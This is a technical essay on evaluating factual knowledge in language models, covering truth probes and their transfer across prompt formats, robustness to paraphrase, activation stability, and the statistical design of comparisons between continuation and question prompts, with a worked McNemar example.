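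A probe that separates true from false statements isn't always detecting truth. In layers 4 to 10, the probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUC close to 0 on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." A probe that only detected whether the city and the country belong together would also get negated statements backwards. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 25, even a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" separated true from false statements about cities, with an average AUC of 0.96. By that depth, the model seems to have a fairly general signal for correctness.

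### Why a probe still depends on the prompt

Reading activations avoids many problems with prompt tests, such as refusals and answers buried in long replies, so a probe can seem independent of the prompt's format.

Activations, like answers, depend on the prompt, because the model produces them while processing text that the tester has chosen. Even the statement "The city of Paris is in France." is a prompt, and it ends in a full stop just as other prompts end in "is" or "A:". Jang and colleagues could restore a missing answer by swapping activations between prompts because the activations differed with the wording.

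Like a true-or-false question, a probed statement already contains the answer, so a probe can't show that the model could produce it on its own.

A tester can check the effect of format by applying an existing probe to text in a new format, or by training and testing a new probe within that format.

| Old probe in the new format | New probe in the new format | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Much the same direction separates true from false in both formats |
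| Fails | Works | The information is there, but in a different direction |
| Fails | Fails | The probe can't find the information, though another method might |
| Works | Fails | The new probe had too little training data or unsuitable data |

### Applying an old probe to a new format

Poulis and colleagues put each statement between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". Probes trained on bare statements were less accurate on these prompts. For simple facts about cities, accuracy fell sharply only in some layers. It fell more consistently for statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list. New probes trained on the longer prompts found truth directions, although sometimes only in later layers or with a lower maximum AUC. Most of the information was therefore still present where the original probes failed.

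For the simple facts, the old and new directions had a cosine similarity close to 0, but the old probe failed badly only in some layers. A low similarity doesn't necessarily make an old probe useless, because many different directions can separate true statements from false ones if their activations lie far apart.

The researchers then varied parts of the prompt. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop hardly changed the direction. Removing "Answer:" brought the direction close to the one for bare statements again, even though the prompt still began with "Is the following correct?" When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright.", the direction still differed from the one for bare statements, though less than with the real question.

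The question alone therefore had little effect, and the full effect required the cue for a reply. After "Answer:", the model is about to reply, so a probe trained there may partly detect the coming reply. That would make the probe even more like an ordinary true-or-false test. Comparing the probes with the models' replies could have settled this, but Poulis and colleagues did not do so.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the loss of accuracy. They trained probes on 1,600 plain statements and applied them to other statements placed in a user's message inside the chat template. The AUC was 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with about 0.98 for a probe used in its own format. They found that the template shifted the scores but left the direction unchanged. A tester who kept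 the old threshold could therefore misjudge many statements, but could reset it by scoring some statements known to be true or false in the new format.

The result for Llama comes from layer 56. In layers 24 to 30, the probe fell to chance under the chat template, even though layer 30 was the best of the listed layers from 18 to 32 at transferring from one collection of plain statements to another. A probe on a layer that works well on plain text may therefore do no better than chance in chat.

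The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sturgeon and colleagues took the activation at the end of the statement, before the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Poulis and colleagues also found little change when the prompt ended with the statement. The text around a statement may matter less than whether the activation comes from the end of the statement or from a cue for a reply.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model that plays a historical figure also changes its internal assessment of facts. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on replies in character, it took on the character in 98% of answers to questions about its identity. They then probed the model's activations on statements the figure would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Charles Darwin. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one,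 the scores rose by only 0.05. The probe could thus help separate what the model tended to say from what it had learned, which the replies alone could not do.

Bao and colleagues come closest to an ordinary knowledge test. They trained probes on simple statements about six topics and applied them to questions followed by a proposed answer. The questions came from MMLU and TriviaQA, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote 20 answers to each TriviaQA question. The probes also worked on both sets of questions, and generally did better when the prompt included worked examples. On MMLU, the results barely changed when three of the five examples were wrong.

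On the trivia questions, 55% of the model's answers were correct. One probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those it accepted were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. This could happen if the probe's threshold didn't suit the new format, though the probe may also have ranked the answers poorly.

Surprisingly, probes trained on simple statements generally had a higher AUC on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. One possible reason is that the model doesn't know many of the MMLU answers. For those questions, the "true" and "false" labels don't correspond to any difference in its activations, so they only add noise to the probe's training. A low AUC from a probe trained and tested on one format is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

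### Training a new probe for each wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, always train their probes on the same wording they test them on, so a failure cannot be the result of reusing a probe trained on different wording.

 They used ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. One dataset consisted of simple true and false statements. The other three paired questions with right or wrong answers, and came from MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The researchers changed the text in five ways:

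- typos, with one to five random changes of characters
- stray punctuation marks, inserted every 5 to 25 characters
- an unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- negation
- machine translation into French and Spanish

They measured the effect with a linear probe, a small neural network and a method called P(True). The last is not an internal probe. It shows the model six worked examples, asks whether a statement is (A) correct or (B) incorrect, and compares the probabilities of the two letters:

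P(True) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. The AUC fell as the wording became less familiar to the model, which the researchers measured by perplexity. They checked this measure against OLMo's public training data and found that versions with higher perplexity tended to contain sequences rarer in that data (a correlation of −0.69). The table shows how the changes affected the two trained probes on the simple statements.

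| Change | Perplexity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, punctuation, word order | Rises | Falls roughly in proportion |
| Translation | Hardly changes | Falls more sharply |
| Negation | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |

The two kinds of test need separating because negation affects them differently. A probe trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones, as Poulis and colleagues found in the early layers, but a new probe trained on negated statements works. P(True), which depends on the model's output, got worse with negation.

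Haller and colleagues also separately analyzed the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in their original form. The AUC started higher on these questions but fell about as steeply. A correct answer to one wording therefore did not guarantee that the probe would work on another.

The comparisons between models are less reliable. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest downward slope with the neural-network probe. But the slope measures the loss of AUC relative to the rise in perplexity, and odd text usually raises perplexity less in a larger model. The same loss of AUC can therefore give a larger model a steeper slope.

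A flat slope can also be misleading, because an AUC that starts near chance can't fall much. For this reason, Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B, whose AUC started at 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes. The same caution applies to electrical engineering, one of their examples of robust knowledge, where the AUC started at only 0.64. For Gemma-3-4B, the linear probe's slope was 0.00 on all four datasets, which could mean that the model's knowledge is robust or that the probe never worked.

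### Fragile knowledge or text that is hard to read

Haller and colleagues conclude that models learn shallow knowledge that depends on familiar wording. But the AUC would also fall if the altered text were harder for the model to interpret. A typo can break a name into unfamiliar tokens. It can even change a date, making a true statement false while its label stays "true".

Differences between MMLU subjects give some support to this second explanation. The AUC fell most steeply in professional medicine and three high-school history subjects. The history questions, which often include a passage to read, are about ten times as long as those in sociology, where the AUC fell much more gently. Length may also affect the slope in other ways, because a few typos raise average perplexity less in a long text than in a short one.

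The choice of layer may also be a cause, because the researchers chose the best layer for the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. Poulis and colleagues found that truth can become readable at a later layer when tasks are harder or instructions are added. If a model needs more layers to process damaged text, the original layer may be too early for the probe to detect truth.

A probe's AUC can fall without any change in the facts the model needs. Poulis and colleagues' probes were almost perfect on counting statements about how many of two cities are in a given country, but the AUC dropped to about 0.8 with three or more cities. The model knew just as well where the cities are, but it had to count more of them.

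Translation is better evidence for fragile knowledge, because the translated sentences are not full of errors and their perplexity was no higher. But machine translation can introduce mistakes, and perplexity is hard to compare across languages because tokenizers split French and English words into different numbers of tokens.

A control probe could help decide between the explanations. It would use the same altered text to detect something that requires little factual knowledge, such as whether a statement is about a city or an animal. If it stayed accurate while the truth probe failed, the failure would probably not be due to difficulty reading the altered text.

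None of the five changes turns a statement into a question. Haller and colleagues also did not test natural paraphrases, because it is hard to generate unusual ones automatically without changing their meaning. Negation, the most ordinary grammatical change in the study, did not harm the trained probes. We therefore can't use the losses from typos and scrambled word order to estimate how much a model loses when "The capital of France is" becomes "What is the capital of France?"

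### Following a fact through different questions

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, measure how far a model's activations move when they change a question's wording, format, context or language. Without training a truth probe, they use prompts that don't contain the answer and record the activation at the last token of the question, just before the model answers. They tested 16 models on 2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematical problems.

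The calculation has three steps. For each kind of change, the researchers average a fact's activations over the different versions of the question. They then use other facts to find the shift, rotation and scaling that best map the changed questions back onto the original ones, and apply this correction. Finally, they divide the distance that remains by the typical distance between two different facts of the same kind. If D is the result, averaged over the last quarter of the layers, then

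stability = 1 / (1 + D)

A stability of 0.5 means that changing the question moved a fact as far as the typical distance between two different facts. Average stability on factual questions ranged from 0.30 for OLMo-2-1B to 0.64 for Llama3-70B, which correspond to about 2.3 and 0.6 times that distance. More accurate models were not always more stable. From Qwen2.5-14B to Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on factual questions rose from 82.5% to 86.6%, while stability fell from 0.445 to 0.394.

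The correction removed 93% to 96% of the squared movement, so most of the change was common to all the facts. This fits the finding that a chat template shifts a probe's scores together. But the correction also includes a rotation, which could turn the activations away from an old probe's direction, as happened when Poulis and colleagues added an instruction.

Shi and colleagues found that stability was related to accuracy on changed questions. They selected items that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered correctly in their original wording, and calculated stability without the kind of change being tested. The model answered 83.8% of the changed questions correctly when stability was high and 66.3% when it was low.

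This doesn't show that unstable activations cause the errors, because well-known facts may both produce more stable activations and be easier to recall. In the last layers, the activation before an answer also largely determines the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the one from the original question, the model recovered the right answer in 87% of cases. Activations may therefore be unstable partly because the model is about to give different answers.

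The researchers also tried to predict which correct answers would turn wrong after a change. For Qwen2.5-7B, a prediction based on the model's output had an AUC of 0.715. Adding stability raised it to 0.717, and also adding a measure of whether facts of the same kind keep their relative distances raised it to 0.733. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the same additions raised the AUC from 0.599 to 0.610 and then 0.615. In these two models, the output alone predicted the errors almost as well as the output and activations together.

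## Designing a comparison that separates format from knowledge

If a model gets more facts right with continuation prompts than with question prompts, the difference may come from the format, but it could also come from the wording of the prompts, the way answers are scored, or lucky guesses. A tester can rule out most of these alternatives, but has to plan for them before running the test.

### Matching the prompts

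The tester writes each fact in a list as both a continuation prompt and a question prompt. The model, the chat template and the number of worked examples should stay the same. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests in several languages, removes two hidden differences before its main experiments. It replaces English cues such as "Question:" with cues in the language of the test. It also adds five worked examples, because without examples the models failed multiple-choice questions that they had answered correctly in open form.

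Both prompts must also call for the same answer. The rewriting rules in *PPU-Bench* require a single fact with one short answer and forbid adding new facts.

Even a well-matched statement and question end in different words, and those words can decide whether a small model produces a fact. A third prompt, which puts the question before the unfinished statement, helps isolate this effect. Comparing it with the ordinary question prompt shows the effect of the ending, while comparing it with the unfinished statement alone shows the effect of adding the question.

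Researchers first developed this approach of changing one thing at a time for models of the BERT generation. *Dissecting Paraphrases* (Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) introduced CONPARE-LAMA, a test that generates 34 million fill-in-the-blank prompts for 60 relations from one master template. The template can add the type of the subject or of the answer, either in a clause ("Paris is a city and is the capital of") or in an appositive, a noun placed beside the name ("The city Paris is the capital of"). The table gives accuracy in percent on the 41 Wikipedia relations from LAMA.

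| Prompt | BERT | RoBERTa | Luke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statement | 27.9 | 20.7 | 23.2 |
| Subject's type in a clause | 33.6 | 28.6 | 29.8 |
| Subject's type in an appositive | 32.1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| Answer's type in a clause | 36.5 | 34.0 | 34.8 |
| Answer's type in an appositive | 26.3 | 25.7 | 23.4 |

Giving the answer's type in an appositive instead of a clause lowered scores by 8 to 11 points, although the kind of information was the same. A tester who compared only the first and last rows for BERT would have concluded that naming the answer's type lowers scores.

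The gains over the simple statement are less trustworthy. For each fact, the researchers tried several possible types in the longer prompts and kept the one that made the right answer most probable, but they tried only one version of the simple statement. The clause and the appositive both benefited from this selection, so the comparison between them is fairer.

### Several wordings in each format

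With one wording per format, the tester measures a single number that contains two effects:

observed gap = effect of format + (effect of the continuation's wording − effect of the question's wording)

Testing more facts makes the left side more precise but doesn't help to divide the right side. Suppose that different wordings of the same format vary around the format's average with a standard deviation of 5 points. The gap between one continuation wording and one question wording then has a standard deviation of about 7 points from wording alone, so a gap of 10 points would not be surprising even if the format had no effect. With V wordings in each format, the standard deviation becomes

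5 × √(2 / V)

Ten wordings per format reduce it to 2.2 points.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much a prompt's layout alone affects accuracy. Their tool, FormatSpread, varies features such as punctuation, spacing, capital letters and numbering, and calculates the gap between the best and worst accuracy. Across 53 classification tasks, with ten layouts each, the median gap was 7.5 points.

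Layout also affected which model scored higher. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under another layout 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant in a paired test on 1,000 examples. This test accounts for chance in the choice of examples but not in the choice of prompt.

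Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, accounts for prompt choice statistically by treating the wordings in a study as a random sample of those the tester could have used. Output format is a separate factor, because changing it may change what the test measures. One demonstration used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, with language models in place of the voters. With one judging model and one wording, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons. Coverage was worse than at 100 comparisons because the additional data narrowed the intervals around the result of that particular set-up.

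*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for test questions. Benchmark accuracy describes performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy estimates performance on the wider population of similar questions. The claim that models recall facts better from continuations is also about a wider population, of both facts and wordings.

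The number of wordings a study needs depends on how much wording affects results for the model and task. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that meaning-preserving changes lowered performance by up to about 21% on widely used benchmarks. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study that varies every factor to find which ones deserve more of the budget.

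*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, separates prompts that raise or lower all scores from prompts that change how the items rank. Similarly, in a test of facts, a wording may make every fact harder to recall, or it may help with some facts and hurt with others.

### Writing wordings that keep the meaning

Most testers have a language model write the paraphrases. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) instructs the model to preserve the truth conditions and leave the name of the answer unchanged. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) adds automatic checks, such as whether the new question differs from the old one and is at least 60% as long. These checks catch broken output, but a fluent question about something else would pass them.

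In *Test-time Augmentation for Factual Probing*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2023) asked each of 12,500 factual questions in 30 ways, added up the probabilities of identical answers and took the answer with the highest total. This raised accuracy for three of seven models and lowered it for the other four. Bad paraphrases were the main problem. When the researchers asked where the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer was buried, seven wordings produced "Erlangen, Germany" and four produced the correct answer, "Heidelberg". One of the 30 wordings, translated into Japanese and back, began "Where are the goodly places?" After the researchers had GPT-3 write the paraphrases and removed one relation that was hard to rephrase, the method helped three of the four T5 models they retested.

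Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, found bad paraphrases much less harmful. People judged 90% of the automatic paraphrases for one benchmark correct and 84% for another, and removing the rest hardly changed how the models ranked. The study averaged over roughly 200 wordings per task, so a few bad ones had little effect. They matter more when 30 wordings determine a single answer. They can also skew a comparison of formats if the paraphrasing model rewrites questions badly more often than statements, so someone should check a sample from each format.

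### One marking rule

Researchers must mark both formats the same way. In the MMLU study, Messing excluded a fifth wording that did not tell the model to answer with a letter. Many replies to it ran on until the software cut them off. The four remaining wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the overall score. If Messing had included the fifth and scored its cut-off replies as wrong, the share would have risen to 70%, and a failure to collect the answers would have looked like extreme sensitivity to wording.

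Grading models can also introduce differences. When three of them judged whether replies were safe, the choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance and the wording of the grading prompt for less than 0.5%. Short factual answers leave less room for disagreement, but a grader may still treat "Sweden" differently from a full sentence giving the same answer. The tester can reduce this risk by extracting the answer first and showing the grader the same line in both cases, such as "Astrid Lindgren, country of birth: Sweden".

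### A worked example

Suppose a tester puts 100 facts to a model in both formats, using one wording for each to keep the example simple.

| | Question right | Question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation right | 60 | 15 |
| Continuation wrong | 5 | 20 |

The model scores 75% with continuations and 65% with questions. The 80 facts on which the formats agree say nothing about which is better, so the test uses only the 20 disagreements. If neither format had an advantage, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, is

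p = 2 × P(at least 15 heads in 20 tosses) = 0.041

At the usual 0.05 threshold, the tester would report that continuations work better. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, the paired test that Sclar and colleagues used.

The tester then removes the subject from every prompt, the control for template priors. Twelve of the correct continuations still produce the right answer, but none of the questions do. Ten of the twelve are among the 15 facts that the model got right only as continuations, and the other two are among the 60 it got right in both formats. Dropping all twelve leaves 88 facts:

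| | Question right | Question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation right | 58 | 5 |
| Continuation wrong | 5 | 20 |

Both formats now score 63 out of 88, or 72%, and the gap has vanished.

This doesn't prove that the formats are equally good, since the model may know some of the twelve facts. If it knows all twelve, the original scores stand, at 75 out of 100 for continuations and 65 for questions. If it got all twelve right by luck, the continuation score drops to 63, against 65 for questions. The true difference could lie anywhere from 10 points in favour of continuations to 2 points in favour of questions.

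The control is also uneven because it removed only facts that the continuation got right, which could only shrink the continuation's lead or leave it unchanged. The model may have answered no questions correctly by luck because it asked who "she" was. A fairer procedure runs the control before the main test and drops every fact whose answer appears without the subject, whether or not the full prompt succeeds. Prompts with invented names can then measure how readily the model guesses in each format.

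The 20 disagreements between formats also need a baseline, because two wordings of the same format will disagree on some facts too. If two continuation wordings disagree on 18 of the 100 facts, changing the format has added very little disagreement.

CONPARE-LAMA shows that an average score can hide large changes in which facts a model gets right when words are added to a prompt. RoBERTa scored higher with either kind of appositive than with the simple statement. But when the prompt included both kinds, it got only 62% of the facts it had got right with the simple statement, compared with 86% when clauses carried the same information.

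Finally, the tester should repeat the comparison with new facts. Jang and colleagues tested their finding that earlier training on several request forms helps a model answer list prompts on two more sets of invented facts. The advantage was 97 points on the first set and 89 on the second, and it appeared in all eight training runs on each. Eight more runs on the second set gave 97 points, so even an effect this large varied by eight points between batches of runs.

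### Combining the results of many wordings

A study that tests many wordings has to summarize the results across them, and the choice of summary can change the apparent result more than the choice of model does. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, show this with MyriadLAMA, which has 100 templates for each of LAMA's 41 relations. They wrote five templates per relation by hand, including one in question-and-answer form. GPT-4 paraphrased each of these 19 times, and people removed poor paraphrases. Their BELIEF measures include how much accuracy varies between wordings and how often two wordings produce the same answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

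| Model and prompt | Average wording | Best wording per relation | Any wording right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (whole-word version) | 13.6 | 45.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama3-8B, no examples | 34.3 | 71.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama3-8B, four examples in the same template | 72.7 | 77.3 | 86.3 |

Worked examples more than doubled Llama's average but left the last column almost unchanged. They probably helped the model respond properly to each wording without making many new facts available. The rows combine statements with question-and-answer templates, so they measure the effect of wording in general.

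The last column counts lucky guesses as well as facts the model has stored. If a model has an independent 1% chance of guessing right with each wording, 100 wordings will give it at least one right answer on 63% of the facts it doesn't know. Lucky matches were also more likely because the marking accepted any output that contained the right answer, and without examples only 16% of Llama's outputs were a single word.

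Requiring a model to succeed on every wording can instead understate what it knows. With 100 wordings, a model that gets each one right 99% of the time would pass on only 37% of facts. Each format therefore needs the same rule and the same number of wordings. The passages and questions in the test by Calderon and colleagues did not meet this condition.

If the tester chooses the best wording and scores it on the same facts, luck also inflates its score. With about 600 subjects per relation, as in MyriadLAMA, the luckiest of 100 equally good templates would beat the average by about 4 points if their successes were independent. That is close to the 4.6-point gap in the last row of the table. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to confirm the best prompt on new examples.

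| Summary | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Best wording, confirmed on new facts | With a suitable prompt, the model reaches this accuracy |
| Average | A typical wording of this kind gives this accuracy |
| Any wording right | The right answer appears under at least one wording, perhaps by luck |
| All wordings right | The answer doesn't depend on which of these wordings the tester uses |
| Summed probabilities | A system that asks several times and combines the answers reaches this accuracy |
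| Range | Accuracy varies at least this much between wordings |

The average is the natural choice for measuring the effect of format, because one unusually good or bad wording can't decide the result. Averaging the predictions themselves can also weaken template priors, since different templates favour different answers. *What Matters in Learning Facts in Language Models?* (2024), an earlier version of the MyriadLAMA paper, reports that this reduced a measure of the bias in BERT from 0.304 to 0.217, where 0 means the prompt favours no answer.

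Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score:

combined = best × (1 − (best − average))

A model gets a high combined score if it does well with its best prompt and doesn't fail on the others. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B reached 74% with its best wording but averaged only 17%, so its combined score is 0.32. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, uses this score. The score is useful for choosing a model for a product whose users write their own prompts, but it doesn't estimate how many facts a model knows.

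### Letting the model list the facts

All these designs test only facts that the tester thought to include. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) instead has models write down everything they know about a subject. It compares each list with about 110 reference facts per subject from Wikipedia and other web pages. Precision is the share of listed facts that the sources support, and recall is the share of reference facts that the list covers. None of the 20 models had a recall above 35%, although the most careful one reached a precision of 93%.

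Three of the models also received six versions of the request. The standard version asked for all facts at once. Another asked for the relevant relations first and then for each relation separately, with worked examples. The other four required the vocabulary of Wikidata or Schema.org, two public systems for labelling data, with or without a fixed list of permitted relations.

The imposed vocabularies raised precision and lowered recall. Under one Schema.org version, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 83.9% but a recall of 11.7%, which gives an F₁ score of about 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the standard request. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did best with the standard request, but Llama 4 Scout's F₁ score rose from 0.11 with that request to 0.20 when it was asked about one relation at a time. The best request therefore depended on the model, even when the model chose the facts.

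Low recall in such a list is weak evidence that a model lacks the missing facts. The standard request suggests 5 to 10 facts for less popular subjects, far fewer than the references contain. Models also differ in how often they return an empty list. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 90 of 500 subjects at low reasoning effort but only 15 at high effort. GPT-5.4 did so for 32 of 100 people but no more than 16 of 100 subjects in any other category, which Giordano and Razniewski suspect is deliberate caution about people. Testing each missing fact with a matched question and continuation would show how many the model can still produce when prompted for them individually.
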